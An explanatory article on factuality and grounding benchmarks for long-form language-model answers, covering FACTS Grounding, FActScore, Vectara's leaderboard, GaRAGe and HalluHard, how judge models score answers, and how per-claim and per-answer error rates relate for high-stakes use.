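# Factuality benchmarks for grounded long-form answers, and what their error rates mean for high-stakes use

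## What it means for a long answer to be grounded, and how it is scored

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write answers of many paragraphs from documents such as contracts, medical guidelines and search results. An answer is grounded when the source supports every statement that needs support. A statement the source does not support is called unsupported, and if it is presented as fact, it is a hallucination. Researchers measure grounding with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. These rules differ widely, so an error rate means little unless the reader knows what the benchmark counts.

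Suppose a user gives a model this short source and asks for a summary: "Paracetamol is a common painkiller. Adults may take up to 4 grams in 24 hours. An overdose can damage the liver." The model writes four sentences.

| Sentence in the answer | Relation to the source | True? |
|---|---|---|
| An overdose of paracetamol can damage the liver. | Supported | Yes |
| Adults may take up to 6 grams in 24 hours. | Contradicts it | No |
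| Americans call the drug acetaminophen. | Absent from it | Yes |
| I hope this helps. | Needs no support | Not applicable |

The sentence about acetaminophen is true but unsupported. If a misprint in the source had put the limit at 6 grams, a dosage sentence that repeated it would be grounded, but false and dangerous. Grounding depends on whether the source supports the answer, not on whether the answer is true. It is an appealing standard because anyone with the source can check it without knowing pharmacology. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts sentences into the same four categories and fails the whole answer if it contains one ungrounded claim.

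### Where the source comes from

Sometimes the user supplies the source, usually with an instruction to rely on nothing else. In other cases the model has to find and cite sources, and the citations themselves can be wrong. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, records separate verdicts on whether a cited reference exists and whether it supports the claim. In one of its examples, a model cites a paper on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and writes that the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. The paper exists and the citation details are correct, but it doesn't support the claim, because SimpleQA's questions were chosen to have answers that should not change over time.

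A model that answers from memory is given no source, so the grader has to choose a reference afterwards, typically Wikipedia or a web search. The score therefore measures truth more than grounding.

Fan and colleagues object that tests which supply a document mix hallucination with instruction-following, since a model may fail simply because it did not keep to the text when told to. This is a fair point about the cause of the error, but the cause matters less to someone who has asked what a particular contract provides. A clause remembered from another contract misleads that reader whatever the reason it appears.

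### What a judge model does

Checking long answers by hand is slow. Two postgraduates recruited by Fan and colleagues took around ten hours to check ten answers to research questions, about 120 claims in all. Most benchmarks therefore use a judge model, a language model that receives the answer, the source or some search results, and instructions for deciding whether that material supports the answer.

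A judge can raise a false alarm by marking a grounded answer as ungrounded, perhaps because the answer paraphrases the source loosely. It can also miss an ungrounded answer, such as one with the 6-gram dose, and pass it. These errors do not necessarily cancel. For example, if 90 of 100 answers are grounded, a judge that raises false alarms on 10% of the grounded answers and misses 30% of the others will wrongly fail nine answers and wrongly pass three. It will report a score of 84% when the true score is 90%. This judge is much worse at catching ungrounded answers than at recognising grounded ones, but it still understates the model's score because there are far more grounded answers to misjudge.

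### From attribution to atomic claims

The current methods grew out of work on attribution. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed that a sentence *s* is attributable to a passage *P* if an ordinary listener would agree with the statement "According to *P*, *s*." Annotators first read the output without the source and decided whether they could understand it. They then read the source and decided whether it supported everything in the output. They judged the output by its meaning in context. In a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, for example, "he was 25 years old" means that Harrison was 25 when the album came out, so the source had to support that full claim. Misleading wording and missing context counted as failures.

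Rashkin and colleagues deliberately did not judge whether an output was true, and they treated source quality as a separate question. They also gave each output a single verdict, so one unsupported span made the whole output fail.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, thought this too blunt for long text. An answer with two-thirds of its facts right and an answer with a tenth of them right would both score zero. Judging sentence by sentence did not solve the problem either: ChatGPT's sentences at the time held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. So they split each answer into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and scored the answer as

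score = (number of atomic facts the source supports) / (number of atomic facts in the answer).

A model's FActScore is the average share of facts in its answers that the source supports, taken over all the prompts it did not decline. Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and had human annotators check the facts against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity, which had a search engine, 71.5%. Those figures are now out of date, but the method is still in use. It weights every fact equally, assumes that the source does not contradict itself, and measures only precision, so leaving things out can raise an answer's score.

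In 2024 Wei and colleagues released LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics that call for long answers, and a checker called SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). SAFE replaces the fixed Wikipedia page with a web search. As Fan and colleagues describe it, a model extracts self-contained claims from the answer. For each claim, it writes five Google queries in turn, taking the earlier results into account, and then decides whether the short snippets returned support the claim. Because SAFE relies on snippets, it may reject a true claim if the supporting passage is in a table or footnote, and it may accept a false one if a snippet is vaguely worded.

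LongFact's measure, F1@K, is also meant to keep short answers from scoring well on precision alone. It combines precision with a rough form of recall, the number of supported facts relative to a target of K. *HalluLens* (2025) reports the effect on two older models. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but its F1@K was only 73.5 with a target of 64 facts, compared with 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo.

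The choice of evidence can greatly change a factuality score, even on the same task. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, give the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that correctly names the director of one of his films. Flaherty's Wikipedia page does not mention the director, so FActScore marks the fact as unsupported, which is correct by its own definition even though the fact is true. Zhao and colleagues built a checker that tries Wikipedia first and then Google, and it gave GPT-4o's biographies of 183 people from the FActScore benchmark a precision of 90% to 95%. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, checked biographies of the same 183 people against passages retrieved from Wikipedia, and GPT-4o-mini scored 13.3%. GPT-4o-mini is a smaller model but hardly that much worse, so most of the gap probably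 comes from the evidence each checker had.

### Two scores and the link between them

A claim-level score is the share of statements that the source supports. A response-level score is the share of answers with no unsupported statements. In the paracetamol example, the source supports one of the three sentences that need support, so the claim-level score is one third and the answer fails at the response level.

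If the source supports each claim with probability *p*, and the claims are independent, then two claims are both supported with probability *p* × *p*, and an answer with *n* claims is clean with probability

P(clean) = p^n.

If each claim independently has a 99% chance of being supported, the chance that all the claims in a 30-claim answer are supported is 0.99^30, or about 74%. Roughly one such answer in four therefore contains at least one unsupported claim. Thirty claims is not unusual, since the biographies in Min and colleagues' study contained between 26 and 41 facts on average, in texts of 110 to 155 words.

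| Support per claim | 10 claims | 20 claims | 30 claims | 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 97% | 90% |

(Each cell gives the share of clean answers if errors are independent.)

The relation also runs backwards. If a share *F* of answers fails, the error rate per claim is

1 − p = 1 − (1 − F)^(1/n).

If 25% of answers fail and each contains 20 claims, the error rate is 1 − 0.75^(1/20), or about 1.4% per claim. With five claims per answer, the same failure rate would mean 5.6% per claim. Readers can therefore infer little about a model's per-claim error rate from a response-level score unless they also know how long the answers are.

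Errors within a single answer are nearly independent of each other. Zhao and colleagues marked each fact in biographies written by GPT-4o as right or wrong. The correlation between errors was about 0.1 for neighbouring facts and indistinguishable from zero for facts further apart. They also planted a false statement in the opening sentence and let the model continue. Precision in the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and precision across all the text after the opening sentence did not fall.

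But their measure compares each fact with the average for its own answer, so it cannot detect whether some answers are much worse than others. In Min and colleagues' data, ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for well-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Errors are therefore concentrated in the answers to hard questions, and more answers are error-free than p^n predicts. Suppose nine answers in ten are error-free, and in the tenth each claim has a 90% chance of being supported. Average support is 99%, but about 90% of 30-claim answers have no errors, compared with 74% if every claim independently had a 99% chance of support.

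Clustering also makes the backward calculation underestimate the error rate per claim. In this example, where 10% of answers fail, the formula gives about 0.3% when the true rate is 1%. If errors cluster, the 1.4% above is therefore better read as a minimum. Without assuming independence, a 1% error rate over 30 claims is compatible with anything from 1% of answers failing (if every claim in those answers is wrong) to 30% (if no answer has more than one error).

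*p* can also fall as *n* grows. Zhao and colleagues found that 94.5% of the facts were right when GPT-4o wrote 100-word biographies, and 90.5% when it wrote 500-word ones. They conclude that the model runs out of things it knows well. They were testing the model's memory, so the same may not happen when the prompt includes a document.

Developers' own reports show how far per-claim and per-answer error rates can diverge. In OpenAI's 2025 chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, GPT-5 with reasoning has a 4.5% error rate per claim and about 7.2 correct claims per answer. If errors were independent, about 29% of answers would contain at least one. The chart reports 4.8%, but it counts only answers with a major error, so the clustering of errors in the same answers can't explain the whole gap and may explain little of it.

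A later announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, compares that model with GPT-5.2 on prompts where users had flagged factual errors. Individual claims were 33% less likely to be false, but whole answers were only 18% less likely to contain any error. If errors were independent and answers equally long, these figures would imply that about 80% of GPT-5.2's answers to those prompts contained an error, which is possible for prompts chosen for past failures. Alternatively, the newer model may have written longer answers, or made fewer errors in the answers that still had some. A developer with both numbers can choose which improvement to advertise.

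### What makes a use high-stakes

Both scores treat the 6-gram dose and the remark about acetaminophen the same way, because each is one unsupported statement and either would fail the answer. But only the dose is a material error, meaning one that would change a decision made by someone relying on the answer.

How much a material error matters depends on the use. The first consideration is cost: a wrong dose can injure a patient, and a wrong release date in a film summary injures nobody. Reversibility matters as well, since an editor can correct a draft but a surgeon cannot take back an operation. The third is the chance that someone notices in time. For a given use, the expected harm per answer is roughly

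(chance of a material error) × (chance that nobody catches it in time) × (cost that nobody can undo).

A use is high-stakes when the last two factors are large, so that even a small error rate does real damage.

Benchmarks usually judge stakes by subject instead, which is easier. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card (August 2026) has a "High Stakes" set of difficult medical, legal and financial prompts, and reports the share of claims with an error and the share of answers with at least one. Fan and colleagues chose legal cases, medical guidelines, research questions and coding. Subject is a reasonable proxy, but the same lease summary carries higher stakes for a tenant about to sign than for a student practising for an exam.

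The chance of noticing an error varies even among Fan and colleagues' four subjects. If a model invents a function that a software library does not have, the program will usually crash when it reaches that line. But if it attributes an invented finding to a real paper, the link works and the title matches, so the reader has to find the relevant passage in the paper to discover the error.

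## Tests that hand the model a document

The most direct way to test grounding is to give a model a document, ask for something the document can provide, and tell the model to use no other source. Researchers at Google and Kaggle, its data-science competition platform, released the best-known test of this kind, FACTS Grounding, in December 2024. It is also one of four tests behind the claim that AI models have hit a 70% "ceiling" on factuality, so readers can easily mistake that figure for a grounding score.

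### The prompts in FACTS Grounding

Jacovi and colleagues had contractors write 1,719 prompts, each consisting of a document from the web, a user's request, and an instruction to answer from the document alone. They published 860 of the prompts and kept 859 private, so that training a model on the public ones would do little to improve its score on the rest.

In one example, the document is an article of about 1,100 tokens (roughly 800 words) on robots that clean skyscraper windows. The user asks how the robots work and what they mean for the people who do those jobs. The article covers the effect on the industry, but a model may also add what it has learned elsewhere about automation and employment. Any such addition is ungrounded, even if it is sensible. Other users ask what a US appeals court concluded about a rule on medical marijuana, or which complications a French hospital found in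 pregnancies after the age of 40.

Some of the instructions also impose a format. One requires headed sections with exactly three bullet points in each, though the user only wants to know which famous economists the document mentions. If the document doesn't contain enough relevant material to fill three bullets, the model has to pad its answer, which probably makes unsupported statements more likely.

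The documents come from finance, technology, retail, medicine and law. They average 2,500 tokens, about four pages, and the longest has 32,000. Google DeepMind (2024) reports that 31.6% of the prompts call for finding facts and 29.7% call for finding and summarising. Much of the rest calls for explanations, comparisons or lists of pros and cons.

Jacovi and colleagues told the writers to avoid requests that need expert knowledge, mathematics, logical reasoning, creativity or an interpretation of the author's tone, then checked every prompt by hand and removed any that did. Failures are therefore easier to interpret, because a model that fails has probably strayed from the text rather than made a mistake in something like arithmetic. The restrictions also make the test easier than a lot of professional work. A solicitor who gives a model a lease often wants to know how two clauses interact,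 or what the tenant will owe after 18 months, and the benchmark leaves out both kinds of question. A model that fails a quarter of the benchmark's prompts would probably fail a larger share of the solicitor's questions.

Models may well have seen many of the documents in training, because they all come from the open web. Jacovi and colleagues offer three reasons not to worry about this. The requests are new, the test measures whether a model keeps to the document and not whether it knows the subject, and all frontier models have trained on large amounts of web text, so none has an advantage. The last reason is weaker than the others because it applies only to the ranking of models, not to their scores. If familiar documents are easier to summarise faithfully, every model's score is higher than it would be for a user whose documents have never been online.

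### How an answer passes or fails

An answer has to pass two checks. The first is grounding: a judge model fails the whole answer if it finds one unsupported claim. The user's message counts as part of the source, so if the user mentions a sister who lives in New York, the model may repeat that.

If the judges checked only whether an answer was grounded in the document, the best strategy would be to say almost nothing. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who supplies a company's annual report and asks for the main reasons revenue fell in the third quarter. The model replies, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." This answer is grounded but useless. The judges therefore also decide whether each answer meaningfully addresses the request, and they mark any that doesn't as "ineligible", which counts as a failure.

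In the first version of the benchmark, all three judges had to agree before an answer became ineligible, so the check caught only blatant evasion. It lowered the average scores of the nine models tested by between 0.4 and 2.9 points, which moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. An answer that gives four of the five reasons for the fall in revenue and omits the fifth would very likely pass. FACTS Grounding therefore mainly tests what an answer contains and offers little protection against omissions, even those that would change the reader's decision.

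The three judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jacovi and colleagues chose them from different companies because models tend to favour their own outputs, by 3.23% on average in this test. Each judge scores a model by the share of the model's answers that the judge passes, and the final score is the average of the three judges' scores. An answer that two of the three judges pass therefore earns two-thirds of a mark.

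The judges often scored the same answers differently. On the public prompts, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers at 84.8%, while GPT-4o scored them at 66.6%. Averaging the judges' scores is a reasonable compromise, but the true score may lie outside their range. The reported margins of error, usually about two points either way, are much smaller than the gap between judges.

### Scores under the first set of judges

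In December 2024, Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental led with 83.6%. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 82.9%, a gap too small to rank one above the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 79.4% and GPT-4o 78.8%. OpenAI's two early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, came last with about 62% each, although they were then among the strongest models at mathematics.

By the summer of 2025 the best score had risen to 87.8%. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) lists that score for Gemini 2.5 Pro, taken from Kaggle's leaderboard. A Google DeepMind product page gives the same figure and identifies the build as a preview version dated 5 June. DeepSeek R1 scored 82.4%, Claude 4 Opus 77.7% and Grok 3 Beta 74.8%.

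The same report shows that grounding improved more slowly than other skills. Between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of failed problems on a 2025 mathematics competition for strong school students fell from 82.5% to 12.0%. The share of failed answers on FACTS Grounding started lower, at 20.0%, but fell only to 12.2%. Size didn't help much either, since the small Gemini 1.5 Flash scored higher on grounding than the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro.

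### Version 2: the same prompts with new judges

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) introduced a second version of the benchmark. They kept all the prompts but replaced the three judges with two newer ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and revised the judges' instructions, after finding that this combination agreed with human raters better than the old one.

Scores dropped sharply. Gemini 2.5 Pro still led with 74.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%) were effectively tied for second. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1%, Grok 4 54.7%, GPT-5.1 50.0% and GPT-4.1 45.6%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 36.2%, so the new judges failed nearly two-thirds of its answers.

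Five models have scores under both versions.

| Model | Score, version 1 | Score, version 2 | Failed answers, version 1 | Failed answers, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.8% | 74.2% | 12.2% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.3% | 69.9% | 14.7% | 30.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.1% | 56.1% | 20.9% | 43.9% |
| o3 | 69.9% | 36.2% | 30.1% | 63.8% |
| o4-mini | 62.1% | 29.3% | 37.9% | 70.7% |

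(Version 1 scores from *Gemini 2.5*; version 2 scores from Cheng and colleagues.)

The models rank in the same order in both versions, but each model's share of failed answers roughly doubled. Any small differences in builds and settings between the two rounds are unlikely to have doubled the failures of five models from three companies, so nearly all of the change must come from the judging.

The drop in passing answers under the new judges amounts to about 15% of the answers that Gemini 2.5 Pro used to pass, and about 48% of o3's. If the new judges were simply failing good answers at random, these proportions would be about the same, so whatever they are catching is much more common in o3's writing. It may be real errors that the old judges missed, in which case the old judges caught only about half of them. Or it may be a habit that the new judges penalize too heavily, such as loose paraphrase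 or a closing remark that goes slightly beyond the text. The totals can't distinguish between these explanations.

The drop from 87.8% to 74.2% doesn't mean that Gemini 2.5 Pro got worse. Anyone who quotes 87.8% today is using a score based on a standard that the benchmark's creators have abandoned.

More surprisingly, newer models did no better than older ones under the same judges. Gemini 3 Pro scored five points below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 nearly 20 points below GPT-5. OpenAI's next release, GPT-5.2, scored higher, and a March 2026 newsletter by Doroshenko put it at the top of the Grounding leaderboard with 76.17%. That is two points above December's best score, a gap about the size of the margin of error, and almost one answer in four still failed. Stronger models have come out since, but scores have moved so erratically between releases that this one is not a reliable guide to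 theirs.

The two judges are Google and OpenAI models, so Anthropic and xAI now have no model among the judges. A preference of about three points for models from a judge's own family might lower Claude's rank by a place or two. It can't explain the large gaps, because OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini came last even with GPT-5 as a judge.

### What the 68.8% headline measures

Version 2 appeared as part of the FACTS Benchmark Suite. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the suite with a table of 15 models, in which Gemini 3 Pro came first with a "FACTS Score" of 68.8%. VentureBeat's *The 70% factuality ceiling* correctly pointed out that no model had reached 70% across the suite, and it wrote of a "factuality wall". These scores don't imply that models get three statements in ten wrong, that three in ten of their answers from a document are unreliable, or that something stops them from getting past 70%.

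The FACTS Score is the plain average of a model's scores on four tests.

| Test | Task | How the authors selected questions | Gemini 3 Pro | Best of the 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Answer at length from a supplied document | Removed requests that need expertise or complex reasoning | 69.0% | 74.2% |
| Multimodal | Answer a question about an image | Kept objective questions | 46.1% | 46.9% |
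| Parametric | Answer a short factual question from memory | Kept only questions that five other models got wrong | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Search | Answer a hard question with a search engine | Dropped questions that a model could answer without searching, and filtered some groups further | 83.8% | 83.8% |

The Parametric test has 2,104 questions about facts such as the boiling point of triphosgene or the win-loss record of a particular boxer. Cheng and colleagues began with questions that reflect what many users want to know and selected those on less common topics. They put each question to five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and kept it only if all five failed.

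They built the 1,884 Search questions in a similar way. Human writers contributed 328 of them, after checking that Gemini 1.5 could not solve them even with search. Another 268 combine facts from several Wikipedia pages, and the authors discarded any of this type that Gemini could answer with ordinary search tools. One of these asks for the sum of the birth years of three boxers who competed at the Olympics in the 1960s. Finally, the authors removed from the whole set every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly without searching.

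A model's score on questions selected this way doesn't measure its accuracy in ordinary use. Suppose users ask 100 questions and older models can answer 80 of them. A new model might score 76% on a benchmark made from the other 20. If it also gets the easy 80 right, it answers about 95 of the original 100 correctly. The filter is meant to leave room for improvement and tell strong models apart, and it does this well, but it makes the error rate look much higher than the one a typical user would see.

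The Multimodal test lowers the average most. It has roughly 1,500 questions about images. Human annotators drew up a list of facts for each question, and an answer passes only if it covers the essential ones and contradicts nothing in the list, the image or common knowledge. One answer, describing a mural of the first nine letters of the alphabet, covered all four essential facts but failed because it said the artist's name was in white text on the mural, when it is in black text below it. No model reached 47% on this test. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro's average would have been 76.4%. A hypothetical model that matched the best result on each of the four tests would still have had a FACTS Score of only 70.3%, so the image questions account for much of the "ceiling".

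The missing 31.2% also isn't all error, because in the Parametric and Search tests a model that declines to answer gets zero, the same as one that makes something up. GPT-5 mini scored 16.0% on the Parametric test, but it declined about two-thirds of the questions, so it answered far fewer than 84% of them wrongly.

By March 2026, according to Doroshenko, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had reached 85.56% on Search and 78.93% on Parametric, each about two points higher than Gemini 3 Pro. The gains are modest, but they suggest that scores have not plateaued.

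Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0% on Grounding and 68.8% overall, but the similarity is a coincidence, and the two scores don't measure the same thing. Grounding prompts were not selected for difficulty, and hard requests were deliberately removed. The Grounding score is the relevant one for anyone who wants contracts or guidelines summarised. It is arguably more worrying than the overall score, because failing an obscure question that five other models also failed is easier to excuse than making an unsupported statement in answer to a simple request with a four-page document in the prompt.

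The overall ranking is also a poor guide to choosing a model for that kind of work. Gemini 3 Pro leads the suite by almost seven points but trails its predecessor on Grounding. o3 is fifth overall and second to last on Grounding. Claude 4.5 Opus ranks below o3 overall because it did badly on the memory questions, but it is far better at keeping to a document, scoring 62.1% on Grounding against o3's 36.2%.

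### Vectara's summarisation leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, runs an older leaderboard with a narrower task. A model has to summarise an article using only its text, without drawing inferences, in at most a fifth of the original length. Vectara's own detection model, HHEM, scores each summary between 0 and 1, and the published hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. Like FACTS Grounding, the leaderboard gives one verdict per answer, but it reports the share that fail, so a lower rate is better.

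The original dataset had 1,000 articles. By 2025 the leading models' scores were so close that the leaderboard could barely distinguish them. Late that year Vectara replaced the articles with more than 7,700 new ones, up to 32,000 tokens long, in ten areas including law, medicine and finance. About half are deliberately difficult. The easy articles include a journalist's account of living with panic attacks, while the hard ones include a passage from an electronic component's reference manual that explains which combinations of pins determine the order in which it tries to start up.

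Rates on the new articles were much higher than on the old ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6% and missed the top 25, although Google had only just released it as its most capable model. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1 all exceeded 10%. Rates were consistently higher for the difficult articles and tended to rise with length. Version 2 of FACTS Grounding also produced worse results for existing models, but Google had changed the judges and kept the prompts, while Vectara changed the articles and slightly adjusted the instruction.

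Vectara's hallucination rate excludes articles that a model declines to summarise. Vectara publishes a separate "answer rate" so that skipping hard articles can't improve a model's position unnoticed. The exclusion affects comparisons with FACTS Grounding, which counts an answer that doesn't address the request as a failure. Suppose a model declines 5 articles out of 100 and hallucinates in 9 of the remaining 95 summaries. Vectara's method gives it a rate of 9.5%, but if declining counted as failing, the figure would be 14%. The gap can't be much larger for models in Vectara's launch ranking, which included only those that answered at least 95% of the time.

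The rules also favour cautious writing. A summary that copied three sentences word for word from the article would almost certainly pass if it stayed within the length limit. A compliance department may want that, but a model that restates a difficult passage in plain language to help the reader runs a greater risk of error, and the hallucination rate doesn't measure whether the summary is easier to understand.

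Vectara has a commercial interest because it sells HHEM and a tool for correcting hallucinations, and its announcement ends by recommending both. This doesn't discredit the results, but outsiders can't check them because the articles are private and a single proprietary model decides every verdict. Google isn't entirely neutral either. Its models led both versions of FACTS Grounding at launch, and a Gemini model was on the judging panel each time. But Google has published half of the prompts and included a competitor's model on the panel, and GPT-5.2's later lead suggests that any advantage to Google's models is small.

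### When the supplied passages don't contain the answer

FACTS Grounding uses only requests that the model can answer from the document. In real systems, a search engine often fetches a handful of passages, some of them useless, and the model has only those to work with. In 2025 Sorodoc and colleagues released GaRAGe, a benchmark for this situation, with 2,366 questions and more than 35,000 passages that people had marked as relevant or not. The model should answer from the relevant passages only, and decline if there are none.

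The models of the time were poor at answering strictly from relevant passages, and the best scored 60% on a measure of this. They were also poor at declining to answer when no passage was relevant, which no model did more than 31% of the time.

GaRAGe can catch a model relying on the wrong document, a failure that FACTS Grounding would miss. Suppose a tenant asks about the notice period in a 2024 lease, and the search engine returns the 2019 lease instead. If the model reports the 2019 notice period, a judge that checks only whether the supplied passage supports the answer might well pass it, even though the answer would badly mislead the tenant. This risk is separate from making claims that the right document doesn't support, and a good score on FACTS Grounding is no evidence that a system avoids it.

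### Why the rates range from a few percent to over 30%

Gemini 3 Pro hallucinated in 13.6% of its summaries in Vectara's test, and 31.0% of its answers failed version 2 of FACTS Grounding. These figures can both be right and may describe the same behaviour.

Length alone could account for the gap. Suppose 1.8% of the model's claims are unsupported, whatever the task, and errors are independent. A summary with 8 claims then has a 13.5% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with 20 claims has a 30.5% chance. These claim counts are invented but plausible for a short summary and a long answer. An advertiser could therefore report an error rate of 1.8%, 13.5% or 30.5% for the same model, depending on whether it counts claims, short summaries or long answers.

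Length may also explain part of the gap between models on a single test. Assuming errors are independent, o3 would score 36.2% against Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2% with the same error rate per claim if its answers contained 3.4 times as many claims. A difference that large seems unlikely for answers to identical prompts. But if o3's answers contained only twice as many claims, its error rate per claim would be about 1.7 times Gemini's, a much smaller gap than the scores suggest.

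The choice of judge matters about as much. The failure rate of every model tested on both versions of FACTS doubled under the new judges, even though the prompts were the same. Vectara's rates might look quite different if those judges scored its summaries. Rates also depend on the source material, as Vectara's separate results for easy and difficult articles show.

A claim that one model "hallucinates 3% of the time" and another "30%" means little if the figures come from different tests, or from different versions of one test. Comparing models on the same version is fairer, but still favours those that write less. A hospital or law firm that wants to know what to expect from its own system would do best to look for a test with documents and answers about as long as its own. If it can't find one, its staff could check 100 typical answers against the source, which would probably be more informative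 than any leaderboard. The result would be uncertain by up to ten percentage points either way, but the gap between the two tests of Gemini 3 Pro is larger than that.

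## Tests that make the model find and cite its sources

People who ask a model about law or medicine often have no document to give it. The model then has to find or recall sources and cite them so that the reader can check its answer. A source it cites may not exist, which is a failure FACTS Grounding can't detect. HalluHard, released by Fan and colleagues in February 2026, measures how often models cite sources that don't exist and how often a real source doesn't support the claim it is cited for.

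### Questions and conversations in HalluHard

The benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of AI legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues. In one question, a mechanic is on trial for assaulting a nurse. A witness is ready to testify that on the night before the alleged crime, the mechanic spoke of going to visit his mother, 1,000 miles away. The model has to say whether this testimony is admissible.

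Fan and colleagues had a small model, GPT-5-mini, write the research questions from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023, which the tested models had probably seen in training. Half the papers had more than 1,000 citations and half had between 5 and 30. GPT-5-mini also wrote the medical questions, from published guidelines such as those of NICE, which advises the health service in England. The coding questions ask for things like five libraries in the language Scala that keep a cluster of computers in sync. Experts in each subject reviewed the questions.

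Each question opens a three-turn conversation. A second language model plays the user and writes each follow-up based on the exchange so far. The tested model must cite its sources as it answers, except in coding, where citations are rare. In the legal conversations, for instance, every sentence that relies on an authority must end with a citation.

To save money, Fan and colleagues ran only 100 of the 250 questions in law, research and medicine, and picked five claims at random from each answer. That gives up to 1,500 claims per model in each subject. They argue that the fixed sample makes the comparison fair between models that write long answers and models that write short ones. It gives each answer about the same weight, but it still rewards a model for sticking to safe claims.

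### Two verdicts on each claim

A model first extracts only the claims that assert something and cite a source for it. It skips bare citations and expressions of doubt. It also skips assertions without a citation, so the test does not directly penalize the model being tested for failing to cite sources as instructed.

The judge then searches the web in up to five rounds and downloads the most promising sources in full, including PDFs. It reads the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words, and gives two verdicts.

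The first is whether the source exists and the citation is correct. This rule is strict. The judge rejected one citation because it gave an article's pages as 637–644 when the article ends on page 645. The second verdict is whether the source supports the claim, and partial support counts as failure. One answer cited a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck for advice on teaching physics. The judge found the general advice in the book, which is to treat struggle as a chance to learn, but not the sample questions for pupils, such as "Can you draw a diagram?" The whole claim failed, although the human annotators would have passed it. (They agreed with the judge on about 88% of these verdicts.)

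A claim counts as hallucinated if it fails either test. If the judge can't open the source, perhaps because the website blocks access, the claim drops out of the calculation.

HalluHard's hallucination rate counts a wrong page number the same as an invented court case. Some of these errors are harmless, since a reader can still find an article if the citation's last page number is off by one, but Fan and colleagues don't report how many.

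For coding, the judge checks the whole answer for packages that don't exist, imports that would fail, and calls to nonexistent functions or options. A single such error fails the answer, so the coding rate is the share of answers that fail, while the other three rates are calculated per claim.

### Scores with and without web search

| Model | Legal cases | Research | Medical guidelines | Coding | Average |
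|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 52.8% | 91.1% | 92.8% | 50.3% | 71.8% |
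| GPT-5-nano | 77.3% | 96.9% | 95.3% | 71.0% | 85.1% |

(Hallucination rates from Fan and colleagues. Lower is better. The first three subjects count claims and coding counts whole answers.)

HalluHard's website, *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, gives a hallucination rate of about 30% for the two models with search. That is right for Claude Opus 4.5 but too low for GPT-5.2-thinking, whose rate is 38.2%. The average is also an odd measure because it combines error rates for individual claims with error rates for whole answers. In the three subjects that count claims, Claude with search averages 30.6% and GPT-5.2-thinking 45.7%. Without search, GPT-5.2-thinking does better, at 60.9% compared with Claude's 71.5%.

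Search made by far the most difference in research and medicine, where it cut Claude's failure rate by roughly two-thirds. In law, it lowered Claude's rate by about 12 points but didn't help GPT-5.2-thinking, whose rate rose slightly, perhaps by chance. Search may matter less in law because so many texts quote the leading cases and statutes. In coding, search halved GPT-5.2-thinking's failure rate, but Claude did slightly worse with it.

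Gemini 3 Pro has no score with search because Google's search tool returned links that the judge couldn't open. All these models date from 2025, and stronger ones have come out since. Within each company's range, the larger and newer models did better, so current models probably have lower rates.

Fan and colleagues wanted HalluHard to be a test that leading models would not soon master, so they deliberately chose subjects full of obscure detail. The 30% rate is therefore not an estimate of how often claims are wrong in everyday use. In OpenAI's chart of real ChatGPT traffic, 4.5% of claims from GPT-5 with reasoning and browsing contained errors. Part of the gap exists because the chart counts factual errors while HalluHard counts unsupported claims, but much of the rest probably comes from HalluHard's harder questions.

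### Real sources that don't back the claim

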